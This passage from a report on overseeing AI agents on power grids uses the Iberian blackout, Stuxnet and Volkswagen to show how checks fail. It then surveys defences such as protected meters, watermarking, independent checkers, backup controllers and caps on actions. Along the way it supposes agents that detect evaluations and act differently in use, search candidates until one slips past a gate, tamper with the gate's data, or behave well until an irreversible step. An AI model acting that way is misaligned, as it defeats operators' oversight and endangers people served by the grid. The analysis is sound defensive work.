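All these errors arose without anyone searching for them. An agent looking for the cheapest way to run a grid might encounter them more often, by relying on the plants that perform better in simulation than in reality, but we can't tell from the investigations how much more often.

### The Iberian blackout

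Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, summarizes the conclusions of a 49-member expert panel from grid operators and regulators. It was the first blackout in Europe caused by rising voltage rather than by overloaded lines or a shortage of generation.

Digital Substation (2026), a trade publication, reports that the operators' coordination calculations on the morning of 28 April had all rated the grid "N-1 secure", meaning that it could lose any single piece of equipment and stay within limits. This test considers failures one at a time, but that day each disconnection led to the next. Generators had been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so when some tripped, the voltage rose and more tripped. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026),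 an account of the final report, puts the loss at more than 2,500 megawatts in about 78 seconds.

The voltage limits were part of the problem. Power Magazine reports that Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Even with an exact prediction, a gate that used the legal limit would have approved a dangerous action, such as one that took the voltage to 434 kilovolts, within a quarter of one percent of the level at which older plants were free to disconnect.

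Many plants did not even meet these requirements. ENTSO-E's press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) states that many protection settings diverged from the applicable rules or did not suit the system's needs. Digital Substation reports at least ten trips that broke the requirements. A simulation that assumed compliance would have shown those plants still running. It would also have missed much of the behaviour of rooftop solar panels, which grid operators could not observe or control.

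In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the network. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps also raised the voltage, which added to the risk of a collapse. An action can pass a check designed for one hazard and still worsen another that the check leaves out. A check based on the DC model, for example, leaves out voltage.

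It is unclear whether any simulation approved these steps. EPRI relied on reports published before the final one and noted that they did not document which tools the Spanish control room had, how those tools had performed, or which arrangement of lines and generators the operator had simulated the day before. One generator meant to help control voltage in the south-west had become unavailable overnight, and the operator did not schedule a replacement. EPRI's review needs to be read with some care because Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with plants in Spain, paid for it.

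Control-room simulations were also limited by their speed. EPRI describes simulations that run every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers them, and warns that rapid switching can outpace them. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. The final cascade lasted about a minute and a half, so a tool on a five-minute schedule would probably not have run during it. A gate that simulates each action before releasing it avoids some of this delay, but only if its estimate of the grid is as recent as the action.

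Simulation was more useful after the collapse. Unlike NERC's engineers, the panel could use simulations to test what might have prevented it, and found that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have. The panel recommended that operators share models of how their grids respond to swings, check that protection settings match requirements, and save a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after a major event. It did not list an attack among the root causes. According to The Sun, Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, had said that nothing in the panel's earlier findings pointed to one.

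### Two deliberate deceptions

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The security analyst Ralph Langner studied its code and described his findings in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). One version of the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the equipment. Both the operators' screens and the automatic alarms used the replayed readings, so everything seemed normal.

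This is the clearest public example of the covert attack that Anand and colleagues discuss, in which someone alters a physical process and hides the effect. The operators and the alarms relied on the same feed, so another alarm using it would not have helped. However, real noise never repeats exactly every 21 seconds, so a detector that looked for repetition could have found the loop. Anyone in the hall could also have seen the broken centrifuges.

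Unlike an AI agent at an action gate, Stuxnet's human designers did not need any check to approve what they did. They knew the plant in detail and used malware to take over its controllers. An agent without access to the readings could not do the same. The comparison is much closer if an agent can write to the data that its gate uses.

The Volkswagen case involved a test rather than a live display. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by measuring emissions with portable instruments as they drove. Two Volkswagens that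 met the limit in the laboratory exceeded it on the road, one by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by 5 to 20.

The laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly, but regulators wrongly assumed that a car behaves on the road as it does in a test. The published test procedure gave the manufacturer enough information to distinguish a test from road driving. The closest parallel in AI is an agent that recognises a safety evaluation, behaves well during it and behaves differently in use.

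The parallel with an action gate is weaker. A gate checks each action just before release, so an agent has no separate test period in which to behave well. To use Volkswagen's method, an agent would have to get one action approved and have another carried out, which proper access control prevents. But operators may also use an agent's record in simulation to decide how much freedom to give it. That decision would be open to the same deception as the emissions test, even if the gate were not.

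In both cases, people deliberately designed the deception, so neither shows that an optimising program would arrive at one by itself. The design search by Brenner and colleagues and Vaid's experiments with faulty tests are better evidence of that.

### Has anyone deceived a state estimator?

No public report appears to document stealthy false data misleading a transmission grid's state estimator. The known attacks on grids were more direct. In December 2015, intruders took control of operators' workstations at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. A year later, malware known as Industroyer sent switching commands at a transmission substation near Kyiv. In December 2025, attackers damaged control and communications equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Grid staff lost contact with the farms, which kept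 producing power.

These attackers sent real commands or cut off the operators' view of the grid. Neither method requires readings that agree with a network model, and the effects were obvious within minutes.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that estimators are safe, because a successful case would be hard to find. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one such case has happened. The absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 2% if the public would have had a 90% chance of learning of it, but only to about 18% if the public would have had a 10% chance.

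Accidental failures suggest that the chance of discovery is low. Investigators usually reconstruct events in detail only after a major disturbance, so they might never investigate a false estimate that only raised costs or used up a safety margin. Records can be incomplete even after a blackout. The first report on the Iberian collapse could not explain some of the early losses of generation, and some plant operators told investigators that they lacked the data. Utilities also have security reasons to withhold details of an intrusion.

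False data injection attacks may also be absent from the record because they are truly rare. They require network knowledge and meter access that are hard to get, and an attacker who has already reached the control room can open breakers without them. But these reasons apply to outsiders who want to cause damage. We can infer little from them about an agent that has legitimate access to an operator's data and whose requests take effect only if they pass a simulation. Hardly any grid has yet had such an agent.

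### What AI does on grids now

Transmission operators' publicly known uses of AI are mostly advisory. Operators have used machine learning for years to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. They began using generative AI more recently, starting with paperwork. *MIT Technology Review* reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator planned to pilot Genie, a program that reads outage reports for its engineers. The same year, PJM, the largest US grid operator, announced that it would work with Google on tools for processing requests to connect new power plants.

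The more ambitious systems, including Mylonas and colleagues' control-room assistant and Rafy and Xia's gates, are still at the research stage. There seems to be no public account of a language model switching transmission equipment without a person's approval.

Software with learned components acts by itself at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, forecasts prices, then automatically trades electricity and dispatches large batteries. A mistake there affects one owner's equipment first, but the same mistake could affect many batteries at once if they follow similar forecasts.

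An AI system's advice can also cause harm, because an operator who checks a proposal against a faulty estimate of the grid's state may approve a harmful action, just as Xia's simulation gate can. A wrong forecast can also have physical effects, because operators use forecasts to decide which generators to run.

Ordinary automation has acted without human approval for decades. Protective relays disconnect equipment in a fraction of a second, and automatic schemes cut demand when frequency falls. Both operated in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The demand-cutting schemes worked as designed but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage, and some relays made the cascade worse. The expert panel recommended more automation, including automatic switching of the devices that absorb reactive power, because operators had been too slow to connect them by hand. Fixed rules can control this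 switching without AI. If an AI agent were used, the same need for speed would make it harder to have a person approve its proposals before they were carried out, so safety would depend more on the automatic check.

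## Defences that give the checker new information

False readings can pass a consistency check only under certain conditions, and engineers have devised ways to remove each condition. Some of these defences give the checker new information, while others leave the error undetected but limit the harm it can do.

| What a hidden error relies on | Defence |
|---|---|
| Someone can alter every affected reading | Protected meters and phasor measurement units |
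| Whoever prepares the false readings knows the current network | Secret or changing network settings |
| Old readings still look current | Watermarked commands |
| Every check uses the same model and data | Separate checkers |
| A wrongly approved action takes full effect | Backup controllers and limits on actions |

### Protected meters

An operator protects a meter by preventing anyone from altering its reading, for example with guards, cameras or tamper-proof communications. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, Bobba and colleagues (2010) proved that, in the linear model, no false data can leave the residual unchanged if the protected readings are enough on their own to determine the state of the whole grid, but that some still can if they are not.

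A hidden change has the form Hc. A protected reading cannot change, so its entry in Hc must be zero. If the protected readings determine the state, c must then be zero, so the change introduces no error. Otherwise, at least two states fit the protected readings equally well, and altering the unprotected readings can move the estimate from one to the other.

In the shop with two tills, the owner could protect the entries for both tills. A false total would then conflict with them and pass the test only if the error were small. If the till entries are exact, the total can be wrong by up to about 4.5 and still pass the 1% threshold, which shifts the estimated total by up to about 3. The hidden error had no limit without protection, so protection gives the designer of a gate a limit on which to base a safety margin.

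The operator needs to protect at least as many meters as the state has unknowns. In Liu and colleagues' 300-bus test, that would be about 300 of the 1,122 meters. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) notes that choosing which meters to protect is a hard combinatorial problem on a large grid, and offers a fast approximate method.

An operator with a smaller budget can protect the most important buses first. In *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2013) calculated the cost on a 57-bus system with 80 meters and 56 unknown voltage angles.

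| Voltage angles to defend | Fewest meters to protect, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 |
| 9 | 25.4 |
| 19 | 34.6 |
| 49 | 51.8 |

Protecting the first bus's angle is expensive because power meters reveal only differences in angle between buses. The operator needs a connected chain of protected measurements from that bus to a reference bus, whose angle is zero by definition. Other buses can then share parts of the chain. Bi and Zhang warn that an operator who protects meters in an arbitrary order may leave many angles exposed during a long installation programme.

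Their method also works for the AC model if someone can falsify only the voltage angles. If they can falsify voltage magnitudes too, the method may still work but is not guaranteed to find the cheapest solution. Protecting meters also doesn't correct the grid's records. A protected meter can still break, and the network model the estimator uses to interpret its reading may be wrong.

### What phasor measurement units add

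A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the voltage angle directly. It timestamps each reading precisely, usually using satellite time, so control-room software can compare readings taken at the same instant hundreds of miles apart. A typical unit reports 30 times a second, whereas conventional systems report every two to four seconds. Bi and Zhang treat a secured PMU as a protected meter that connects its bus directly to the reference bus, replacing the long chain.

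*Smart Grid Integrity Attacks* (2011) shows that p + 1 secure PMUs at well-chosen buses can neutralise a given collection of p attacks. Two PMUs are enough for one attack because a false state has to change the angle between some pair of buses, and secure PMUs at those two buses would show the true angle. But the operator has to know which attacks to prepare for, and finding the smallest sufficient number of PMUs is again computationally hard.

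Installing the device costs much more than buying it. Young, Silverstein and colleagues (2014), in *Deployment of Synchrophasor Systems*, interviewed nine North American companies and found that each unit had cost $40,000 to $180,000 to buy and install, with hardware typically making up less than 5% of the total. These figures date from 2011–2013, and costs have since fallen considerably. At one utility, upgrading communications had multiplied the installation cost by seven. Another estimated that meeting the security rules for data used in operating decisions doubled it. An action gate would need data that meets those rules.

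Coverage in a region can be much lower than national figures suggest. The Department of Energy's *Advancement of Synchrophasor Technology* reports an investment of about $358 million in the United States and "near 100% visibility" of the high-voltage network. *Linear State Estimator Deployment for Real-Time Power System Monitoring* (Silva-Saravia, Nath and colleagues, 2022) reports that American Electric Power, a large utility, had units at only 19 of its 90 substations at 345 kilovolts in one region. Software calculated the voltages at 30 more from nearby units. Those calculations rely on the recorded properties of the lines, so they are not independent evidence about the lines.

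The units also depend on accurate clocks. On a 60-hertz grid, a timing error of 46 microseconds shifts a measured angle by one degree. For a line whose flow is 1,000 megawatts times the sine of the angle difference, that shift changes the calculated flow by about 17 megawatts. Operators therefore have to protect each unit's time signal as well as the unit and its communications.

### Secret and changing network settings

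False readings stay hidden only if they fit the current network. Bi and Zhang (2014) propose keeping the exact reactances of some lines secret, so that an outsider's false readings fit a slightly wrong model and leave a residual. This needs no new meters. However, an outsider can gradually learn how the flows are related from past readings, and secrecy does not protect against an AI agent that received the network model for its planning.

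Moving-target defence changes the settings repeatedly so that old knowledge goes out of date. On a grid, operators can do this with devices that adjust a line's reactance. In the earlier triangle of lines, halving one line's reactance changed the loop rule to

0.5P₁₂ + P₂₃ − P₁₃ = 0

Suppose the true flows are 40, 20 and 40 megawatts, which obey this rule. Someone who knows only the old settings adds 6 megawatts to the first and last readings. The additions would have cancelled out under the old rule, but under the new one they leave a discrepancy of 3 megawatts. If each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, that is twice the typical discrepancy from noise, so a single set of readings might not be enough to reveal the change. A larger change in reactance would make the discrepancy easier to detect.

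Larger changes also waste more energy. Suppose two identical lines together carry 100 megawatts. Losses on each line rise with the square of its flow, so an even split wastes the least. A split of 55 and 45 raises total losses by 1%, and a split of 60 and 40, which is twice as far from even, raises them by 4%.

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues apply the idea to control systems in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*. They attach an auxiliary system with its own sensors. The auxiliary system's behaviour depends on the real process and changes according to a secret random sequence. In a test on a standard process with four water tanks, they added four auxiliary quantities and two sensors. An attacker who knew the whole sequence could change the water levels while remaining perfectly hidden, but one who knew only the statistical distribution of the settings was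 easily detected, even when the disturbance was small.

The defence therefore depends on hiding the settings from anyone who might prepare false readings and on sending the checker every new setting promptly and correctly. If an update goes missing, the defender's own change causes a mismatch between the checker's model and the grid. A change to one line also tests only the part of the model that includes that line.

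### Watermarked commands

An attacker can replay old sensor readings, as Stuxnet did, without a model of the network. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence that adds a small random signal, or physical watermark, to the commands. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) describes the purpose as detecting counterfeit sensor outputs.

For example, the operator of a water tank could switch the inflow at random between 1.9 and 2.1 litres a minute. An accurate gauge would follow today's pattern, but a recording from yesterday would not. The difference in any one minute might be smaller than the gauge's noise, but the mismatch would become clear over a few hundred minutes.

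Satchidanandan and Kumar show that, in a plant with one input and one output, a false sensor that does not know the watermark cannot introduce significant distortion undetected, however small the watermark is. A stronger watermark mainly speeds up detection. Their result concerns what the false readings add to the plant's apparent noise in the long run. It does not rule out a constant offset in the gauge of a tank like the one in the example, because the gauge would still show the right rises and falls.

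Watermarking continually degrades control because, as *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) puts it, the signal is "essentially a disturbance acting on the physical plant". Weerakkody and colleagues measured this effect with a standard score that penalises both deviations from the target and control effort. They demonstrated replay detection on the four tanks using a watermark that raised the score by 30%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They also compared watermarks that raised it by 10% to 100%.

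An adaptive watermark can reduce the conflict between detection and performance. *DynaMark* (2025) describes a program that learns when to strengthen or weaken the signal. In tests on a physical stepper motor, the program distinguished replayed readings from the motor's actual response in real time. With a fixed watermark, a tighter limit on lost performance made detection worse. Anand and colleagues describe multiplicative watermarking, which passes the readings through a secret filter and undoes the change with a second filter at the other end of the link. When the two filters match, the watermark need not disturb the process.

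Weerakkody and colleagues point out that an ordinary watermark does not reveal false data whose effect on the residual is independent of the operator's commands, such as a fixed offset added to live readings. Watermarking therefore tests whether readings are current but only partly tests their accuracy.

That test could still be useful for checking reports from an AI agent. If an operator makes a small change without telling the agent, a report based on live meters should show the effect of the change, whereas flows calculated from an older state would not. This would work only if the agent could not read the command log, since it could use the log to calculate the expected effect.

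### Separate checkers

A second checker can catch an error the first misses, but how often it does depends on what they share. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. The programs were individually reliable, but more than one failed in 1,255 of the cases, far more than independent failures would predict. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

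Separate teams can make similar mistakes because the same parts of a problem are difficult for everyone. Checkers for a power grid can also make the same errors because they share components or assumptions, such as the same manufacturer's model of an inverter or the same simplification of the physics. Suppose each of two checkers approves 5% of unsafe actions. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of unsafe actions pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6% pass both, ten times as many.

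Searching erodes the benefit further. In the earlier example, a gate wrongly approved 16% of the actions that would take a line to 105 megawatts. An agent that can submit ten candidates, with unrelated errors from one to the next, has these chances of getting at least one past every gate:

| Gates that must all approve | Chance that an unsafe action passes |
|---|---|
| One gate | 82% |
| Two gates, correlation of 0.5 | 48% |
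| Two gates, independent errors | 23% |

With 100 candidates, the chance is 92% even for two independent gates. The second gate also refuses some safe actions. If an action would really take the line to 95 megawatts, one gate refuses it 16% of the time, and two independent gates refuse it 29% of the time. Two gates protect better if the agent does not learn which one refused, because it has less information about either gate's errors.

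Checking with different software does not help if both programs start from the same false state. American Electric Power's PMU-based estimator, for example, is meant to provide a separate view of the grid when the main control system fails. It takes voltage and current readings from separate instruments, but it builds its network model from the same file as the main system and receives breaker and switch statuses from that system. A wrong switch record can therefore cause errors in both estimators, even though Silva-Saravia and colleagues call the PMU-based one a "fully independent data source".

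The new estimator also gives no accidental warning like the one MISO's staff had in 2003, when their estimator failed to solve. It is linear and always produces an answer, so its users have to rely on the residuals and separate checks of the data.

Separate evidence about the disputed quantity improves an action gate more than a second program does. Xia's recheck worked because it used independent meters, except where both calculations relied on the same wrong phase labels. A designer can look for shared inputs like these by tracing every input of both checkers back to the meter, file or person that supplied it.

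### Backup controllers and shields

The simplex design is meant to keep a system safe when its complicated controller makes mistakes. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha describes a system in which the complicated controller normally operates the equipment and a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its normal flight controller with one based on the older 747's control laws.

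The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. Suppose the flow on a 100-megawatt line can rise by at most 2 megawatts a minute, and the backup controller needs five minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must transfer control to the backup before the flow exceeds 90 megawatts. If the model is right, the line stays within its limit whatever the complicated controller does. However, operators can no longer use the last 10 megawatts of the line's capacity in normal operation.

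A shield applies the same principle to a program that learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute in advance which actions could lead to a violation of a formal safety rule. The shield either gives the program a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden choice with a safe one. It therefore accounts for an action's later effects, unlike a gate that checks only whether the next state is within limits. The shield needs a model of everything relevant that the program's environment might do, which can become very large.

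Both designs assume that the monitor sees the true state. In the example, if false data lower the estimated flow by 15 megawatts, the monitor does not transfer control until the line is carrying 105 megawatts. Anand and colleagues review a version that addresses this problem. A secondary controller beside the plant uses sensors that nobody can attack and adds its own commands to those that arrive over the network. Researchers have derived conditions under which this design keeps the plant within a safe set of states, and engineers can check those conditions by computer.

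Grids already use something similar. Protective relays disconnect equipment based on local measurements, which a false estimate in the control room does not change. But a relay protects its own equipment and can worsen conditions on the rest of the grid, as some did in Spain and Portugal in 2025. It can also be hard to define a safe fallback for a whole grid. Stopping is usually safe for a machine tool, but a grid with an overloaded line may need someone to act.

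### Limits on what an action can do

Operators can also limit the size of each action or the total change an agent makes. Anand and colleagues review methods for setting such limits on control equipment so that even a hostile command cannot drive a plant into a dangerous state. Tight limits also weaken the response to ordinary disturbances, up to the extreme case of a controller that cannot be misled by network data because it ignores all of it, and so provides no control.

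If the designer knows the largest error that can stay hidden, the cap follows from a simple condition:

estimated flow + largest hidden error + total permitted change ≤ limit

If the estimate is 70 megawatts, the possible error is 15 and the limit is 100, the agent may add up to 15 megawatts. This cap has to apply to the total added since the last independent reading, because a cap of 5 megawatts per action would allow 60 megawatts in an hour if the agent acted every five minutes.

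Reversible steps give operators a chance to correct a mistake. They can usually close a line again soon after opening it, but this does not restore power if opening the line has already started a cascade. The checker therefore has to predict whether an action is reversible, and an error in its model can make that prediction wrong too. Engineers can instead write a fixed list of actions that always need further checks. The list will sometimes delay harmless actions, and it covers only dangers the engineers have thought of.

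Observing the grid after each step exposes some model errors, as Xia's trial step did, but it can miss others because equipment does not always respond in proportion to the size of the step. Suppose a power plant disconnects at 435 kilovolts and that setting is missing from the model. A request to raise the voltage from 430 to 436 kilovolts is carried out in two equal steps. The first step raises the voltage to 433 kilovolts, as predicted, so it does not reveal the error, and the second step disconnects the plant.

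A gate can refer difficult cases to a person, but this adds protection only if the person knows something the gate does not. In 2003, MISO's staff finally learned that a line was out from a phone call to a neighbouring operator. A presentation about New England's grid, published by the industry forum NASPI (2019), describes a similar fallback for when the main monitoring system fails. Staff read instruments in the substations, calculate what the generators should do and give the instructions by telephone. The process is slow and prone to human error, but it does not rely on the failed system.

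### Which limits hold against an agent that waits

An agent might behave well until it reaches an irreversible step, either because it has a harmful goal or because the situation is new to it, so its good record could be misleading. After 1,000 actions without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But this applies only if the next action resembles the earlier ones, and an irreversible step may be the first of its kind.

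Any limit that operators relax as they come to trust the agent can therefore fail when it is most needed. Observing the system after each step also fails if the damage is complete before the next reading arrives. Requiring actions to be reversible works only if the gate correctly identifies those that are not.

Protected measurements do not depend on the agent's past behaviour. Neither does a cap on total change, provided that software outside the agent enforces it and nobody raises it because of a good record. A backup controller with its own trusted sensors also remains effective if it can still recover the system after the agent's worst permitted action, which it cannot do if one permitted command can destroy a transformer.

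Human approval can also be an effective defence if the approver obtains independent evidence before the irreversible step and has the authority to refuse. This takes time that operators may not have in a cascade like the one in Spain and Portugal. For emergencies that fast, engineers have to decide in advance which irreversible actions automatic equipment may take and which local measurements must support them.
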